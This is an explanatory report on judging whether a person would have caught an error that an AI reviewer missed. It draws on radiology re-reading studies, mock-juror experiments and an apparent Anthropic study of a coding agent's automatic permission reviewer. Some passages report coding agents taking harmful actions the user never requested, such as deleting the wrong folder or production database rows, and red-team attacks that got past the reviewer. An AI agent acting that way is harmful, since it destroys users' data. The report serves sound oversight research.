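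Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to ask people why the outcome might not have happened. For example, an investigator might ask the panel to explain how the engineer could have read the deletion request and reasonably thought it safe. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues write that several researchers have neutralised hindsight bias by prompting people to consider alternative outcomes. But Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in studies that didn't. Their comparison covers many methods, and the studies probably differed in other ways, so this method may still work. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a panel is unbiased because it has filled in a box headed "alternative explanations".

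Even where prompting works, people may need the prompt every time. Munnich and colleagues set out to study whether people can learn to do without it. General training in resisting cognitive biases seems to help a little. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of such training, with 10,941 participants, and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations. The same improvement in hindsight bias would remove a good part of an effect of 0.39, but the average covers many biases, and hindsight bias may not be typical of them.

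A panel can also write down its verdict before it learns the outcome. The case for this is based more on reasoning than on trials. The people who misremembered their forecasts about Nixon's trips could not have done so with the forecasts in front of them. The two heart studies, which used the same seven-point scale, also give weak evidence that an earlier answer may reduce the outcome's effect on later ratings. Baron and Hershey's students rated both versions of the physician's decision, and many said that they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Their ratings differed by 0.90 points between success and death, compared with 1.36 points in the later study, where participants had no earlier answer to repeat. The evidence is weak because the samples and settings differed, and the students' first rating already followed an outcome.

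Recording judgments takes almost no effort, however, and it makes any later change visible. If four of five engineers approve the deletion request on Monday and all five call it obviously dangerous on Tuesday, after hearing about the lost folder, the investigator should use Monday's figure.

### When an AI found what the person missed

An AI's finding can affect how people judge a human error, much as knowing the outcome can. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested this with mock jurors in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, they recruited 1,334 US adults, who read about a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality. The abnormality was a brain bleed in a stroke patient in one case and lung cancer in the other. The jurors answered one question, whether the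 radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of each story, which the researchers assigned at random. The radiologist used no AI in one version and an AI system in the other four. The system either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some jurors also learned how often such a system is wrong. The radiologist's error and the patient's injury were the same in every version.

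Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025) that a radiologist who misses something an AI correctly finds could fare worse in court than one who misses it without AI.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* summarises the earlier experiment and notes that disclosing the AI's error rates can make jurors more lenient towards the radiologist. This is sensible. If nine out of ten scans an AI flags turn out to be normal, a radiologist who overrules a flag is usually right, and being wrong once doesn't show that she was careless. Without the error rate, jurors hear only about the flag that turned out to be correct.

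The team's next study, from 2026, varied whether the radiologist read a brain scan before seeing the AI's result. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the 282 participants read about a scan on which the AI had correctly flagged an abnormality and the radiologist had seen no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, and saw no bleeding either time. In both versions, the patient received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered irreversible injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

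Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with about 53% when the radiologist read it twice. If the two groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-point difference is roughly 11 to 33 points. The jurors may have been rewarding effort, since reading a scan twice seems more diligent. They may also have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two versions differ in both respects.

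The double reading is useful to an investigator, largely apart from blame, because it records what the radiologist concluded before seeing the AI's result. The file therefore shows that the radiologist missed the bleeding unaided, which nobody could know from a single reading. An AI reviewer that works alone leaves no record of what a person would have concluded. A company could create one by having engineers give their own verdicts on a small random sample of requests before they see the AI reviewer's.

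### When a stronger AI finds the error later

A company that investigates an incident months later may have a better model than the one that failed. Suppose its newest model, given the deletion request, immediately flags the command and explains that `$HOME` points to the real folder. This doesn't show that the error was obvious or that the engineer would have caught it, though the company could easily draw that conclusion.

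That inference is partly sound, because the model's answer shows that its input contained enough information to find the error. If the engineer's screen would have shown the same material, her chance of catching the error rises from 22% to 36%, as in the earlier breakdown. She would still have had to notice the problem at her sixtieth prompt, and the model's success is very weak evidence that she would have. Even the increase to 36% isn't justified if the model read the whole session log and her prompt would have shown only one line.

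The mock-juror studies suggest that people will conclude more than this, but they don't measure how much more. In both studies, jurors had a good reason to be harsh, because the radiologist had seen the AI's correct warning and overruled it. Some may also have thought that the bleeding must have been easy to see if a computer could detect it. Only the second thought applies to a model that becomes available months after the decision. To isolate it, researchers could give jurors a scan that a radiologist had read without AI and tell half of them that a newer system had since found the bleeding. They could then ask all the jurors how many radiologists would have caught it, and compare the answers with how many actually do.

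Until someone runs that experiment, an investigator can at least check how much evidence the newer model's finding provides. If someone asked the model what was wrong with the command, it was doing an informed review, with the same advantage as a person who knows the outcome. It should instead receive the request among many others, with the AI reviewer's original instructions. The investigator should also count its false alarms, because flagging the deletion along with 200 of the other 719 requests in a batch would show only that the model flags many commands.

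If a newer model also approves the deletion, that doesn't prove a human reviewer would have approved it too, because AI systems tend to miss the same things and a person may catch them. Whether or not the model approves it, the human panel should record its verdicts before anyone mentions the result.

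## Blind re-reading of missed cases in radiology

Radiologists have spent decades studying whether a colleague would have caught what someone else missed. The X-ray that the first reader cleared is still on file, so another radiologist can read it without knowing what happened to the patient. A company can often run the same test on a request that its AI reviewer approved. But the radiologists' answers vary enormously with the design of the review, so an investigator who picks a design carelessly could get almost any result.

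### Interval cancers

Most of this work comes from breast screening, in which healthy women have a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every few years. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Where women attend every two years, most studies report 8 to 21 interval cancers per 10,000 screens (Houssami and Hunter, 2017, *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*).

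To find out why the screen was clear, radiologists go back to the old mammogram and usually compare it with the one from the time of diagnosis. They then put the cancer into one of four classes. Houssami and Hunter give these results for 1,012 interval cancers in Spain:

| Class | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True interval | Invisible at screening, visible at diagnosis | 48.2% |
| Occult | Invisible on both mammograms | 11.3% |
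| Minimal signs | Something subtle at screening, unlikely to justify calling the woman back | 17.2% |
| Missed | Visible at screening, but the readers overlooked or misinterpreted it | 23.2% |

True interval and occult cancers are shared failures because no reader could have seen them on the screening mammogram, whereas another reader might have caught the missed cancers. The deletion request would also be a shared failure if nothing on the engineer's screen had let her work out what `$HOME` meant.

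Minimal signs are harder to classify, and the line between them and missed cancers can depend heavily on the definitions used. *Reclassification of interval cancers and implications for disclosure of audit* compares an old and a new set of definitions on the same 470 interval cancers. Under the old definitions, 54 were false negatives, or missed cancers. The new definitions reclassified 34 of those as minimal signs, leaving 20 false negatives.

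The cases in these studies were missed by a radiologist, and often by two reading independently, so re-reading measures how often radiologists catch what other radiologists missed. People may well do better on an AI system's misses, because two radiologists with similar training probably overlook similar things. The percentages therefore don't apply to engineers and coding agents, but the effects of the review design probably do.

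### What the readers know

Hofvind and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers*, tested four review designs on the same 231 interval cancers from Norway. Six radiologists with 9 to 34 years of mammography experience read the mammograms. The blind designs mixed the interval cancers with 117 screen-detected cancers and 373 normal cases.

| Review design | Interval cancers counted as missed | Share of 231 |
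|---|---|---|
| Blind, individual readers | 46 | 19.9% |
| Blind, pairs of readers | 54 | 23.4% |
| Informed, individual readers | 83 | 35.9% |
| Informed, readers in consensus | 78 | 33.8% |

The readers scored each case from 1 to 5. Hofvind and colleagues also tried counting a cancer as missed only if at least four readers gave it a 2, "probably benign", or higher, which lowered the share missed to 17%. When they required a 4, "probably malignant", only three cancers, or 1.3%, counted as missed. The share of interval cancers counted as missed on the same X-rays therefore ranged from one in three to one in 77, depending on the rule.

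Houssami and Hunter describe a smaller experiment, by Ciatto and colleagues, that varied only what the readers knew. Six radiologists read the same 100 mammograms three times, two weeks apart. Twenty of the mammograms came from women who later had interval cancers. At the first reading, the radiologists had not been told about interval cancers, and they classed an average of 24% of the 20 as missed. At the second, they knew that the set included interval cancers, and the average rose to 33%. At the third, they also had the mammograms from the time of diagnosis, and the average rose to 42%. Some of the rise may come from familiarity, since all six did the readings in the same order. At the second reading, the radiologists were in roughly the same position as an engineer who is told that one of the commands she is reviewing caused an incident.

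Hindsight can make a large difference to what people see. In *Previous mammograms in patients with impalpable breast carcinoma*, Harvey and colleagues (1993) re-examined the earlier mammograms of 73 patients whose cancers could not be felt but had shown up on a later mammogram. Blind reviewers saw evidence of cancer in 30 patients (41%). Reviewers who also had the later mammogram saw it in another 25 (34%), bringing the total to 55. Most of those 25 cancers appeared only as an asymmetric density, a patch that looks denser than the same area of the other breast. Harvey and colleagues concluded that failing to spot such a patch isn't necessarily negligent.

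Informed review is still useful for ruling cases out. If reviewers who know where the tumour was can't find it on the old film, a blind reader had no real chance. In terms of the engineer's five steps, informed review tests whether the evidence was visible, but it is a much weaker test of whether she would have noticed it.

Most screening programmes seem content with informed review. Of the programmes that answered the survey in *Interval cancer audit and disclosure in breast screening programmes*, ten re-read the images, and only three of those did so blind. Informed review makes sense if the main purpose is teaching, because a trainee learns more once somebody has pointed to the tumour. The British guidance *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers* emphasises the teaching benefit of review.

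In the Spanish study *Tumor phenotype and breast density in distinct categories of interval cancer*, radiologists gave a provisional verdict from the screening mammogram alone, then a final one after seeing the diagnostic mammogram. The provisional verdict is the better guide to what a colleague would have done, but it probably still overestimates how often a colleague would have caught the cancer, because the radiologists knew they were looking at interval cancers.

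### Decoys and false alarms

Radiologists in Stockholm found that reviewers identified about half as many interval cancers as missed when the films were mixed with decoys. Moberg and colleagues (1999), in *Two models for radiological reviewing of interval cancers*, had reviewers read interval cancers both on their own and among other films. *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) gives the figures for 59 of the cancers, which the researchers mixed with 416 other films, so that about one in eight was an interval cancer. The reviewers identified 25% to 27% of the cancers as missed when they saw only interval cancers, and 12% to 15% when the cancers were mixed with the other films.

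The films hadn't changed, so the likely explanation is that a vague shadow seems worth reporting when every woman in the pile has cancer.

Even one in eight is far above the rate in ordinary screening. By Houssami and Hunter's figures, Stockholm's screening programme found about 48 cancers per 10,000 screens in the 1990s, and another 21 appeared before the next screen. Together, that is about one woman in 145, compared with about one in six in the mixed pile, counting 15 cancers that screening had found. To review 59 interval cancers at their natural rate, the readers would have needed about 28,000 films. Some researchers avoid this problem by mixing old cases into the daily workload. In one pilot study that Houssami and Hunter cite, readers who saw interval cancers this way flagged some of them less often than reviewers who knew what they were looking at.

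A company with a single incident has an easier task, since an engineer can review one bad request mixed in with 100 ordinary ones in an hour or two.

Decoys also reveal how readily the reviewers raise an alarm, and the results can be embarrassing. Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, asked five outside experts to re-read 239 Norwegian screens made with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several X-rays. They counted a screen as flagged if at least two of the five gave it a 2 or higher:

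| What happened to the woman later | Screens | Flagged in blind review |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancer | 19 | 10.5% |
| Cancer found at the next screening round | 91 | 42.9% |
| Clear again at the next round | 90 | 47.8% |
| A false alarm at the original screening | 39 | 89.7% |

The experts flagged healthy women at least as often as women with cancer. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because a mark on a cancer case counted only if it was at the site of the later tumour, while a mark anywhere counted on a healthy woman. Even so, the 42.9% is weak evidence that a typical radiologist at work would have caught four in ten of those cancers.

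The same study is an exception to the rule that informed reviewers find more misses. When the five experts reviewed the 91 cancers again with all the information, they classed only 18.7% as missed. The informed review required an obvious finding at the cancer site, whereas "probably benign" had been enough in the blind review. For this reason, Moshina and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures.

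An investigator can use the false-alarm rate to check whether a panel behaves as people do at work. Anthropic reported that users approve more than 90% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Suppose half of a panel of engineers refuse the deletion. If they also refuse 40% of the harmless decoys, they are far more suspicious than people ordinarily are, and the result is weak evidence of what would have happened at the time. If they refuse only 3% of the decoys, the deletion did stand out from the harmless requests.

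A blind review is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report on 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Three radiologists read them blind, discussed any that one of them found suspicious, and judged that 37 (31.1%) had needed further investigation. But the set they read contained 242 interval cancers and only 90 normal mammograms, so almost three-quarters of it was cancer. They sent 54% of the 119 cancers to discussion, while about 10% of all cases in the programme normally reach that stage. Subelack and colleagues don't report how many of the 90 normal mammograms the radiologists flagged, so we can't tell how much of the 54% was due to what was visible on the mammograms and how much to heightened suspicion.

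### Finding the right error

A reader can call a woman back for the wrong reason. In the Stockholm review with decoys, two of the three reviewers marked the wrong place in almost as many interval cancer cases as they marked the right one. Counting any mark as a catch would have nearly doubled those two reviewers' scores.

An AI system can give a mammogram an intermediate or high risk score without placing its strongest mark on the tumour. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, ran an AI system on the screening images of 46 interval cancers. It gave an intermediate or high risk score to 27 of them (59%), but its strongest mark fell on the tumour in only 16 of the 46 (35%).

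An alarm raised for the wrong reason may still prevent the harm. Moshina and colleagues point out that follow-up tests on the wrong spot might turn up the real tumour. Similarly, an engineer who refuses a deletion command because she wants to keep the temporary folder for debugging has saved her files, though she never recognised the error and would probably approve the same command the next day. Reviewers on a panel should therefore give a reason with each refusal. All refusals are relevant to whether the loss would have happened, but only those that mention the real folder count as catches and suggest that people could be relied on next time.

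### Readers and thresholds

The number of readers who have to agree, and how suspicious they have to be, can change the result as much as hindsight does. These are the five outside experts' blind readings of the 110 Norwegian cancers from the 2024 study, counted in six ways:

| Lowest score that counts | At least one reader | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, "probably benign" | 52% | 37% | 25% |
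| 3, "intermediate suspicion" | 45% | 25% | 14% |

Individual readers also differed widely. One expert gave a score of 2 or more to 16 of the 91 cancers found at the next screening round, and another gave such a score to 45. If only one expert had reviewed the cases, the result would have depended mostly on which expert it was.

Counting rules of this kind don't show what a single reviewer would have done. Suppose each of five engineers has a 30% chance of stopping the deletion, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stops it is 83%, that a majority do is 16%, and that all five do is 0.2%. A company could truthfully report any of these figures. But the deletion would have gone to only one engineer, and her chance of stopping it was 30%, which is the average share of individual engineers who stop it.

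A different rule applies when the reference reviewer is a team. In the Norwegian programme, two radiologists read every screening exam, and it goes to a discussion if either gives it a score of 2 or more. A review meant to estimate what this system would have done should copy the whole process, including the discussion. The threshold should be the one that triggers action in the reviewer's actual work. An engineer at a prompt can only approve or refuse, so a panel member who approves the deletion but notes that it looks slightly odd has let it through.

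Where the readers come from seems to matter less. In Stockholm, radiologists from the units that had made the original mistakes were no more lenient than outsiders, although McCann cautions that the insiders knew outsiders were reading the films too. Houssami and Hunter list an Italian review of 103 interval cancers in which outsiders classed 18.4% as missed and insiders 17.4%. If that holds elsewhere, a company can use its own engineers, who know its systems, provided they haven't heard about the incident.

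### Blind readers in court

Lawsuits over missed diagnoses usually rely on informed review, because both expert witnesses and jurors know the scan is disputed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, even lay jurors can see it and are hard to persuade that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

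To limit hindsight bias, a consensus statement from Central and Eastern Europe, *Use of Diagnostic Imaging Modalities in Modern Screening, Diagnostics and Management*, recommends that experts in breast-imaging disputes simulate the real-life situation and rely only on what was known at the time. Fischhoff's students were given much the same instruction and mostly failed to follow it.

For *Objective Determination of Standard of Care* (2010), Semelka, Ryan and colleagues sent a CT scan from a settled lawsuit to 31 radiologists who knew nothing about the lawsuit or the outcome. The scan, a set of X-ray cross-sections, was of a patient with major trauma. Four expert witnesses for the plaintiff had identified three findings that the original radiologist did not describe: fractures of the third and tenth thoracic vertebrae, in the upper and middle back, and a 1-millimetre widening of the joints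 at the tenth. The researchers sent the scan along with five others, chosen to resemble an emergency department's caseload.

Nineteen of the 31 readers reported the fracture of the tenth vertebra. None reported the other fracture or the widening. The lawsuit depended on the widening, according to Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice*. Spokane Journal's *Study questions use of paid experts in malpractice cases* reports that all 31 got the control scan right and that 30 of 31 got a similar trauma scan right. Those scans served the same purpose as planted errors, by showing that the readers were able to find injuries and were trying to.

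This study is the closest model for investigating a single AI failure because it showed one disputed case to many readers, whereas the screening studies showed many cases to a few. Even so, 31 radiologists is a small sample. If none of them sees a finding, up to about one in ten radiologists in general might still see it. Nineteen of the 31 (61%) saw the fracture of the tenth vertebra, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 76%.

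The result also depends on what counts as the error. Most of the panel would have caught a fracture that the original radiologist hadn't reported. The fracture was at the same level of the spine as the widening, so reporting it might have led to further scans that revealed the widening as well. The study can't show whether that would have happened, because it ended with the radiologists' reports.

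Live Science concluded that there was no negligence, since all 31 radiologists would have made largely the same call. But negligence depends on what a radiologist should have done, and a panel only shows what radiologists would do. A court could in principle decide that they all ought to do better. In practice, it would be hard to call a radiologist careless for missing something that 31 colleagues also missed.

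### AI scores beside the radiologists' verdicts

The Swiss study also ran an AI system on the 119 interval cancers. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 for how confident it is that cancer is present. With 50 as the dividing line, its scores compare with the radiologists' blind verdicts as follows:

| | AI score of 50 or more | AI score below 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists wanted further investigation | 19 | 18 | 37 |
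| Radiologists did not | 11 | 71 | 82 |
| Total | 30 | 89 | 119 |

If a score below 50 counts as a miss, the AI system missed 89 of these cancers. The radiologists picked out 18 of those, a conditional catch rate of 20%, compared with 31% of all 119 cancers. One would expect this gap if some cancers are hard for everyone. The 20% isn't an estimate for AI misses in general, because the original human readers had already missed all 119.

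Subelack and colleagues see promise in the 11 of the 82 cancers (13.4%) that the AI system scored at 50 or more and the radiologists did not flag. But by their figures, 13.4% of women without breast cancer also score 50 or more, so the system may have been doing no better than chance on the 82. The researchers couldn't check whether it had marked the right places, because they didn't have the diagnostic mammograms.

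The Norwegian study from 2026 checked whether the AI system had marked the right place. Three radiologists, who knew where each tumour was but not what the AI system had marked, classed 8 of the 46 interval cancers as missed at screening, 19 as showing minimal signs and 19 as invisible. The AI system gave its top risk score to 7 of the 8 missed cancers and put its strongest mark on the tumour in 5. It also gave the top score to 4 of the 19 invisible cancers, but marked the right place in only one of the 19. Radiologists who knew where to look could therefore see, at least faintly, nearly every tumour that the AI system located.

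The two studies tested whether AI would have caught what people missed, which is the reverse of an investigator's question about the deleted folder. But they suggest that people and AI systems often fail for the same reason, which is that the image contains too little information. They also show that a high score can easily be mistaken for a correct detection if nobody checks what the system was reacting to.

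### What a re-reading can't reproduce

A panel member's verdict has no consequences, so flagging a healthy woman in a study frightens nobody. Moberg's 2003 thesis, *Incidence and interval breast cancers in retrospective assessment*, found that recalling more women to miss fewer cancers would probably worry too many healthy women to justify the gain. Radiologists at work have to consider that harm, and engineers at work lose time whenever they refuse a harmless command. On a panel, both have little reason to avoid false alarms. Panel members are also free of the fatigue and routine of daily work, which probably makes them flag more cases too.

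The panel's materials may also differ from the original reviewer's. The outside experts in the 2024 Norwegian study complained about the image quality, and some may have been used to other manufacturers' machines. In the deletion case, a panel that sees the full path is reviewing a different request from the engineer, who would have seen `$HOME`.

A re-reading also does not show what would have happened after an alarm. The panel wanted to investigate 37 of the Swiss cancers further. Of these, 15 had led to further investigation the first time, including some biopsies, but the doctors had still not found the cancer. In those cases the original readers had noticed something, and the failure came later. An engineer might likewise question the deletion, then approve it after reading the agent's assurance that the folder is temporary.

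The original screening records may preserve some of what a panel can't recreate. In *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023) looked up the scores that two radiologists had independently given at screening, before anyone knew about the cancer. At least one radiologist had given a score of 2 or more in 21% of the interval cancers that an informed panel later classed as missed, compared with 8% of those it classed as true negatives. The panel's verdicts were therefore somewhat related to what the radiologists saw at the time. But in 79% of the cases the panel classed as missed, neither radiologist had seen anything worth a comment in the course of their ordinary work.

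The engineer's approval history is the same kind of record. If the company's logs show that she refused three of the last four recursive deletes an agent proposed, that is evidence of how she decides at her own desk under her usual workload, which no panel of colleagues can supply.

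## Studies in which people and AI judge the same cases

The most direct way to measure the conditional catch rate is to give people and the AI reviewer the same errors and record both verdicts on each one. Each error is then caught by both, only the AI reviewer, only the person, or neither.

In the Swiss comparison, radiologists and AI judged the same cases, but these included only cancers that human readers had already missed. To find out whether people would catch the errors an AI reviewer misses, researchers have to start from a full set of errors, including those that people normally catch.

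### Anthropic's planted commands

In a study it published in August 2026, Anthropic compared how people and its AI reviewer judged the same commands in its coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

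The AI reviewer blocked 937 of the commands and the testers refused 143. Only the AI reviewer stopped 800, and only the testers stopped 6. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| AI reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the AI reviewer's 116 misses, a conditional catch rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval: about 2% to 11%). The other 110 were shared failures.

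The testers refused 143 commands and approved 910, so from the totals alone they could have caught anywhere from none to all of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer missed. If their misses had been independent of the AI reviewer's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. They caught 6, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. So the commands that got past the AI reviewer were harder than average for people too, even though Anthropic had chosen all of them to be clearly dangerous.

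The testers may not have recognised any danger even in those six cases. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of all permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, they would have refused three or four of the 116 without spotting any danger. Anthropic's article doesn't give the testers' refusal rate on ordinary prompts or their reasons for refusing.

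The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. The engineer in the opening example was on her sixtieth request, so the invented 22% chance that she would catch the deletion looks too high. The 5% covers all the planted commands, including those the AI reviewer caught. If catch rates on the commands it missed fall in the same proportion, her chance would be about 2%, but six catches are far too few to check this.

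### How far the 5.2% applies

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose. An engineer working on her own project has more reason to be careful and knows better what belongs there. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than people usually are. It is also unclear how closely they resemble working engineers. They are described as professional testers in the article but as paid developers in Anthropic's chart of the results.

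The confidence interval may also be too narrow. It was calculated as if the 116 misses were independent, but the article doesn't give the number of different commands the vendor used. If many testers saw the same few commands, the misses might come from only a handful of commands, and the result would depend heavily on which ones they were.

The kind of error matters more than any of this. A command that the vendor inserted is unrelated to what the tester asked for, whereas most of the real misses that Anthropic examined in March 2026 depended on whether the user had consented. Users may be much better at catching errors about consent, so the 5.2% could be far too low for real incidents of that type.

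Measuring this rate on Anthropic's 52 real cases would overstate how often people catch the AI reviewer's misses. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so some are in the sample because a person caught them. Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know about every error, whether or not anybody notices it.

The figure also describes one version of one product, tested by the company that sells it. After the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the AI reviewer with synthetic cases, Anthropic strengthened it and Apollo tested it again on new cases. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Each such change alters what the AI reviewer misses, and people may be better or worse at catching the new misses.

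These doubts don't come close to reversing the overall comparison, because testers would have to do many times better in their own projects to match a reviewer that blocked 89% of the commands. But an investigator explaining a particular miss should treat 5.2% as a rough guide to how often people clicking through prompts catch obvious dangers unrelated to the user's request.

### The comparison of real sessions

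Anthropic also compared manual approval with automatic review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones.

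These figures can't give a conditional catch rate, because each session had only one kind of review. They are also weaker evidence about which kind is safer, because users choose their own mode. If they keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as the engineer at Gusto does, manual sessions will contain more harm even when people review them well. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

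"Manually approved" may also overstate how much anyone reviewed. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may never have reached a person. Such cases would be a reason to change the rules, but they would be weak evidence of whether people catch the harmful actions they see.

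### Second breast cancers

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar table for radiologists doing their normal work. It covers 454 women at one Seoul hospital who had already had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. The researchers ran an AI system on each woman's mammogram and compared its result with the radiologist's original report. They counted the AI as having found the cancer only if it scored the image above 10 out of 100 and marked the right place.

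| | Radiologist found it | Radiologist missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system found it | 205 | 66 | 271 |
| AI system missed it | 38 | 145 | 183 |
| Total | 243 | 211 | 454 |

The radiologists found 53.5% of all the cancers but only 38 of the 183 that the AI system missed (20.8%, 95% confidence interval 16% to 27%). Here too, that share could have been anywhere from 0% to 100% based on the totals alone.

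The AI system's scores suggest that some cancers were harder for both it and the radiologists to find. Its median score was 80.9 for cancers that the radiologists also found and 33.4, closer to its cut-off of 10, for cancers that only it found. If the hospital raised the cut-off to 50, the AI system would miss more cancers, including many that radiologists find easily. The conditional catch rate would then probably rise without any radiologist getting better. An investigator who borrows a published rate should check that the AI reviewer had a similar cut-off.

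The radiologists had more information than the AI system. They could compare the mammogram with earlier ones, and at this hospital they usually had an ultrasound scan too. Jung and colleagues therefore caution that the study doesn't directly compare the two on mammograms alone. This is less of a problem for an investigator, who wants to know what the human reviewer would have done with the information she would really have had. If a company's engineers can see command output that its AI reviewer can't, a test should give the engineers that output.

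Jung and colleagues suspect that surgical scars in the images caused the AI system to miss some of the 38 cancers. Its makers had developed it for general screening. Of the women with these cancers, 68% had kept the treated breast after surgery, compared with 41% of those whose cancers only the AI system found. If scars were the cause, those misses were prediction errors that better training could fix.

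The 145 cancers that both the AI system and the radiologists missed on the mammogram are shared failures. Doctors found them using ultrasound, MRI and other methods. Replacing the AI system with a radiologist looking at the same mammogram would not have caught them. The true number of shared failures may be higher, because the table can't include cancers that no method had found by the end of the study.

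These are the miss rates in the two studies under each arrangement a company or hospital might choose:

| Who can stop the error | Planted commands | Second breast cancers |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 11.0% | 40.3% |
| A person alone | 86.4% | 46.5% |
| Either of them | 10.4% | 31.9% |

Adding a person would have been worthwhile for the cancers, where it would have cut the miss rate by eight percentage points. For the planted commands, people would have had to check every command the AI reviewer approved to stop another six out of 1,053. The figures in the last row depend on people checking just as carefully when they know an AI has already looked, which neither study tested.

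### What each side tends to miss

For *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, a Dutch-led team (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) selected 26 cancers on which people and AI had disagreed and asked 14 radiologists to describe them. An AI system had missed 15 of the cancers, and human readers had missed the other 11. The radiologists knew that the cases were difficult, but not whether the AI or the human readers had missed each one.

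| | Missed by AI | Missed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Median size | 9 mm | 21 mm |
| Readings that found no visible lesion | 29% | 16% |
| Readings that called cancer "very likely" | 20% | 32% |

The people had missed larger and more suspicious tumours than the AI system had. Van Winkel and colleagues conclude that people more often overlooked the cancer, while the AI system more often detected something and classified it as harmless. The claim about the AI system is a guess. Some of its scores were close to its cut-off, which suggests that it had detected something, but every miss scores below the cut-off by definition.

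The same distinction fits coding agents fairly well. Anthropic's AI reviewer had usually recognized the danger in the real cases it failed to catch, while a tester who approves a clearly dangerous command on the sixtieth prompt has probably not read it. In the deletion example, the AI reviewer recognized that the command would delete a folder but was wrong about which one. To catch that error, the engineer would have to read the command and judge it better than the AI reviewer did. A prompt that makes people pay attention would help only with the reading.

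The study is too small to support much more than this. Ten of the 11 cancers that people missed came from one hospital in Padua. The study also counted a cancer as missed by people if the AI system flagged it and at least one reader didn't, even if most of the readers caught it.

By contrast, a cancer counted as a miss by the AI system only if at least one reader had caught it. But when the 14 radiologists looked at these 15 cancers, they rated cancer very likely in only one reading in five, so one reader's catch is weak evidence of what most readers would do.

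### Measuring shared errors with a single number

Researchers who compare people with AI often report one number instead of the four groups. The simplest is the share of cases where both are right or both are wrong, but this is high for any two accurate reviewers. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the share is 82%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a correction for this in *Beyond accuracy*. Their measure, error consistency, is

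κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what independent errors would produce. A κ of 0 means that the two sides' errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases. When both sides are equally accurate, there is an intuitive reading, which Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. A κ of 0.3 is what would result if one side copied the other on 30% of the cases and worked independently on the rest.

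Geirhos and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures for a fifth of a second, including some that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They measured how much two observers' errors overlapped beyond chance, using a statistic called κ. It averaged 0.331 between pairs of people, 0.068 between people and a standard image-recognition network, and 0.711 between two networks with quite different designs. The networks failed on much the same pictures as each other, but their errors were almost unrelated to people's.

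Newer systems have overlapped with people more. The image models in *LAION-C* (2025) had κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 with people. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tested how people and models group shapes, the strongest models reached 0.54 to 0.59, above the average of 0.489 between two people. That comparison somewhat favors the models, because the researchers scored them against the average of ten people, which may be easier to match than one person. The three studies also used different pictures, so they don't establish a trend. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that people and AI fail independently just because they work differently.

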